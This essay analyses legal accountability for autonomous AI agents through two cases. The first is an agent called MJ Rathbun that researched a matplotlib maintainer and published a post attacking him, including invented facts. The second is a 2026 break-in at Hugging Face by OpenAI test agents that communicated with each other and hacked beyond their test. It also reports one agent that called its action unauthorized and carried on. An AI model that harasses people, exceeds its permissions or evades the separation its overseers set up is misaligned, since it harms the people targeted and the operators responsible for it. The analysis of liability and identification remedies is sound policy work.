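An agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a GitHub pull request offering matplotlib a minor speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written up the task so that new programmers could learn from it, and had spent longer doing so than he would have needed to make the change himself. He closed the pull request.

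The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published a roughly 1,100-word attack on him on its blog and linked to it from the matplotlib discussion. In the post, it called him insecure and prejudiced and presented invented details as facts. The agent later posted an apology, but it left the attack up and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post.

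The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Everyone could see who was responsible for the article. The site withdrew it and admitted the error within days, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, and contrasts it with the agent, which he calls "untraceable".

### What the operator had asked for

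MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install without proving who they are. A text file called a "soul" document describes each agent's personality, and the agent can rewrite the file. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deployed such an agent was responsible for it in theory but impossible to find in practice. He publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

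The Decoder reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In the account that Shambaugh reprints, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After people complained, the operator told the agent only that "you should act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

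The soul document described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be "an asshole". It contained no order to attack anyone. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. GitHub's records support the first possibility because they show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. But the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point. Logs from the operator's server might have settled the question, but Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*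 (2026) reports that the operator was deleting the server.

### What Shambaugh could do about it

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped. He asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He quickly published his own version of events, which he thinks protected his reputation. He had the time to do this and already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, which would not be true of most victims.

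Shambaugh appears not to have sued, and a lawsuit would have been difficult. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a claimant under American law must prove a false statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault and damages, and the framework assumes that the speaker is an identifiable human. American law largely protects opinion, and much of the post was opinion about Shambaugh's motives. For the invented facts, he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order GitHub and the AI companies to hand over their account records. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, and Shambaugh might have spent thousands of dollars identifying someone who couldn't pay damages.

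He would have had little hope of suing a company instead. American law generally protects platforms such as GitHub from liability for what their users post. A model's developer is a possible defendant, but a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation lost in 2025 (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). ChatGPT had falsely linked the host to embezzlement, but the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. Many people did believe MJ Rathbun, so a court might see that case differently.

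Canadian law would have suited Shambaugh better. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, an analysis by the law firm Bennett Jones, explains that a Canadian claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intention. It suggests that courts might hold someone liable for giving an agent its role and objectives, or for leaving out safeguards. The operator had arguably done both, but Shambaugh would still have needed the operator's name.

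### What a duty to name someone would have changed

If GitHub had held a verified name for the agent's operator, Shambaugh could have complained on the first day. The operator, no longer anonymous, would probably have taken the post down quickly. A court could have ordered the operator to keep the logs.

The threat of being identified might also have led the operator to prevent the attack. Unlike Mr Hale at the letting agency, the operator could rewrite the agent's instructions, require approval for each post, or switch the agent off. Few people in the other cases had as much control over what a machine published in their name. Reading a few blog posts a day takes perhaps ten minutes.

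Someone who deliberately gives an agent its own accounts is unlikely to volunteer a name. GitHub's terms of service already make the human who sets up an automated account responsible for what it does, but they require only a valid email address from that person. Matplotlib's rule was stricter, and the agent attacked Shambaugh after he enforced it.

GitHub would therefore have to verify everybody's identity, because an agent can pose as a human. Many programmers use pseudonyms, some to avoid trouble with an employer or a government. A public list of names could expose them to the kind of pressure that Hierta's straw editors helped him resist. A better rule would require GitHub, or an independent body, to keep the names secret and release one only when a court orders it.

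### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. A report by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with each other, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

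Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator made no such quick admission.

OpenAI has answered as a company in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" and lists only the company as its author. It reports that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the significance of those signs was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. It names neither the team nor the leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

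OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment, but the work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot establish which managers should have stopped them.

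In November, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls it a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The court has not yet ruled, and no individual appears to be a defendant.

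The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", and that OpenAI said "every major AI lab" faces the problem. OpenAI's objection is fair if the state is treating it more harshly than its competitors. But if every major laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

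### One person for 1,200 agents

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other in about a week. At 30 seconds each, a single editor would need 583 hours to read them, or about 15 working weeks.

However, one person could have answered for the testing programme, much as a British senior manager answers for the system she runs. OpenAI used automated monitoring on much of its other work but not on this evaluation. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Before the tests began, a named head of testing could have been required to explain why they did not need such monitoring. The team that noticed the warning signs in May would also have known whom to tell.

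OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules give particular people the power to refuse, which is the hardest thing for an outside regulator to create. But the rules are internal, so OpenAI can change them.

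The company would have to name someone senior. The engineer who starts an evaluation is the human closest to it and would be an obvious person to blame if it went wrong, even though she may have no say over the monitoring budget or the launch date.

The Hugging Face case was also simpler than it might have been, because all the agents belonged to one company. Srinivasan (2026) points out that an agent may now split a job and pass the parts to agents built by other companies, while the liability rules now being written assume a single agent. She wants policymakers to require records that trace who did what.

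If the 700 attacking agents had belonged to 700 different people, naming all of them would bring back the problem of many hands. Suppose the agents had done $700,000 of damage. If each person owed an equal share, Hugging Face could claim $1,000 from each, which is less than it would cost to sue one of them. The law could instead make each person liable for the full amount and let anyone who paid it recover the others' shares from them. Hugging Face could then sue the richest, but a hobbyist whose agent had passed on one message might owe $700,000.

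### Ways to make someone findable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the first legal question after any harm is "Which AI Did It?" This question is hard to answer because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, existing login and record-keeping systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action online, so they don't help much.

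The simplest remedy is an agent identifier, which works like a car's number plate. The agent presents a code to each website it uses, and the website records it. After an attack, a court can order whoever issued the code to reveal the operator. AI Frontiers describes a design that ties agents to humans, and it argues that identifiers must keep track of an agent's copies and mergers, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. An operator can evade the system by leaving the code off, since an agent without one looks like any other visitor, or by getting a code from a foreign issuer that checks nobody's identity.

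Besides identifying people, a public register could be combined with proof of financial responsibility and a power to suspend the agent. An article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) proposes this, drawing on the rules for aircraft, ships and lorries. It tests five existing liability doctrines on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and all five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible.

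Operators would need a reason to register. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would offer them limited liability, so they normally could not lose more than they had put into the registered entity. Courts could remove this protection if other safeguards failed. Limited liability might attract honest businesses, but it would also let a company put its riskiest agent into an entity with almost no assets, so the register should require insurance as well. Operators could still avoid these rules by registering in countries with lax ones, as many shipowners do, and an agent is much easier to move than a ship.

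A third proposal is for the register to list one individual as the "human of record" for each agent, as a court lists the lawyer for each party. This proposal follows the responsible-editor model most closely, and a company could evade it by paying someone like Mr Hale a small fee to lend his name to 10,000 agents. Two rules from Swedish press law would help. One makes the owner liable for a sham appointment, and the other requires the editor to live in the country. Limiting the number of agents per person would make stand-ins more expensive, though a company could still hire several.

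The fourth device is verified delegation, which Tobin South and colleagues set out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). A user proves who she is to an identity provider, such as the company that runs her email. She then signs a digital permit specifying which agent may act for her, what it may do and when the permit expires. A website checks the permit before it lets the agent act. A permit could have allowed MJ Rathbun to submit code but not to publish anything about a named person. An operator could evade the system by renting somebody else's verified login, or by giving the agent her own password so that the website mistakes the agent for her. Websites would also have to decide which foreign identity providers to trust.

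All four devices depend on someone turning away agents that lack the right credentials. GitHub or a payment company could do this, because an agent needs their services and they could check a permit in milliseconds. An employer who receives a letter about a tenant has no way to check one quickly. The devices would also have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, since an agent breaking into a server does not present a permit.

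### Objective standards of care

Some scholars would rather change the liability of whoever builds or uses the agent than look for an individual to name. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems have no intentions, while much of the law depends on what someone intended. They would therefore hold the people and companies behind such a system to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and ask what precautions they took. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human.

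Under such a standard, Shambaugh would not have to prove that the operator wanted to hurt him. He could argue that a reasonable person who tells an agent to blog often and answer critics on its own would at least read posts that attack someone by name. He estimates a 25% chance that the operator directed the attack or a human wrote it. A rule that required intention would hold someone responsible only in those cases, while a duty of care could also hold the operator responsible in most of the other 75%. The operator's best defence would be that the agent had rewritten its own soul document, but the operator had let it do so.

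California makes a similar argument about precautions in its suit against OpenAI. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by blaming the system's autonomy. A California law in force since January 2026 largely settles this by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the attack.

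Disputes about foreseeability can be slow and expensive. An article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI proposes that American courts decide whether someone owed a duty of care by using clear categories that favour claimants. Courts would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the defendant broke that duty and caused the harm. The proposal covers personal injury, which neither incident involved, but the same approach would have spared Shambaugh an argument over whether the operator owed him a duty of care.

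### Liability without fault

If operators were strictly liable, the operator in Shambaugh's case would be liable whether or not they had ordered the attack, so nobody would need the deleted logs to find out. Hugging Face could recover the cost of its investigation and repairs without learning who at OpenAI knew what in May.

American constitutional law is an obstacle to no-fault liability in cases like Shambaugh's. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has barred states from holding publishers liable without fault for defaming private individuals, at least on matters of public concern. No-fault liability is easier to apply when an agent spends money without permission, as OpenAI's Operator reportedly did, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025).

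It also works badly when the operator is poor, for the reason Shavell gave, unless the law requires insurance. And it compensates only for damage that occurred. Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million. OpenAI could pay that and carry on, even if the same practices risked a far more expensive attack next time. A court order to change those practices, which California wants, would address the risk directly.

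### Duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and three colleagues, proposes that the law place duties on the agent itself, without making it a person with rights. Developers would have to build the agent to obey certain laws, such as the ban on hacking, and to refuse illegal orders from its user. One advantage over relying on a named person is that the legal check happens before every action, at the agent's own speed.

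Such a duty might have stopped MJ Rathbun from presenting invented facts about Shambaugh as true, but only if the agent had known they were false. It might not have stopped the rest of the post, since calling someone insecure is legal. Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT or Claude, when used through their own websites, would refuse to write such an attack. The operator used other software, so the duty would have to apply to a model wherever it runs. Such a duty is hard to enforce once someone has downloaded a model to a private computer and can retrain it.

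OpenAI's records show that at least some of the agents could recognise the relevant rule but did not reliably follow it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to trying to solve its task. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". A court would still have to impose any penalty on OpenAI, which would have to decide which of its staff were responsible for fixing the problem.
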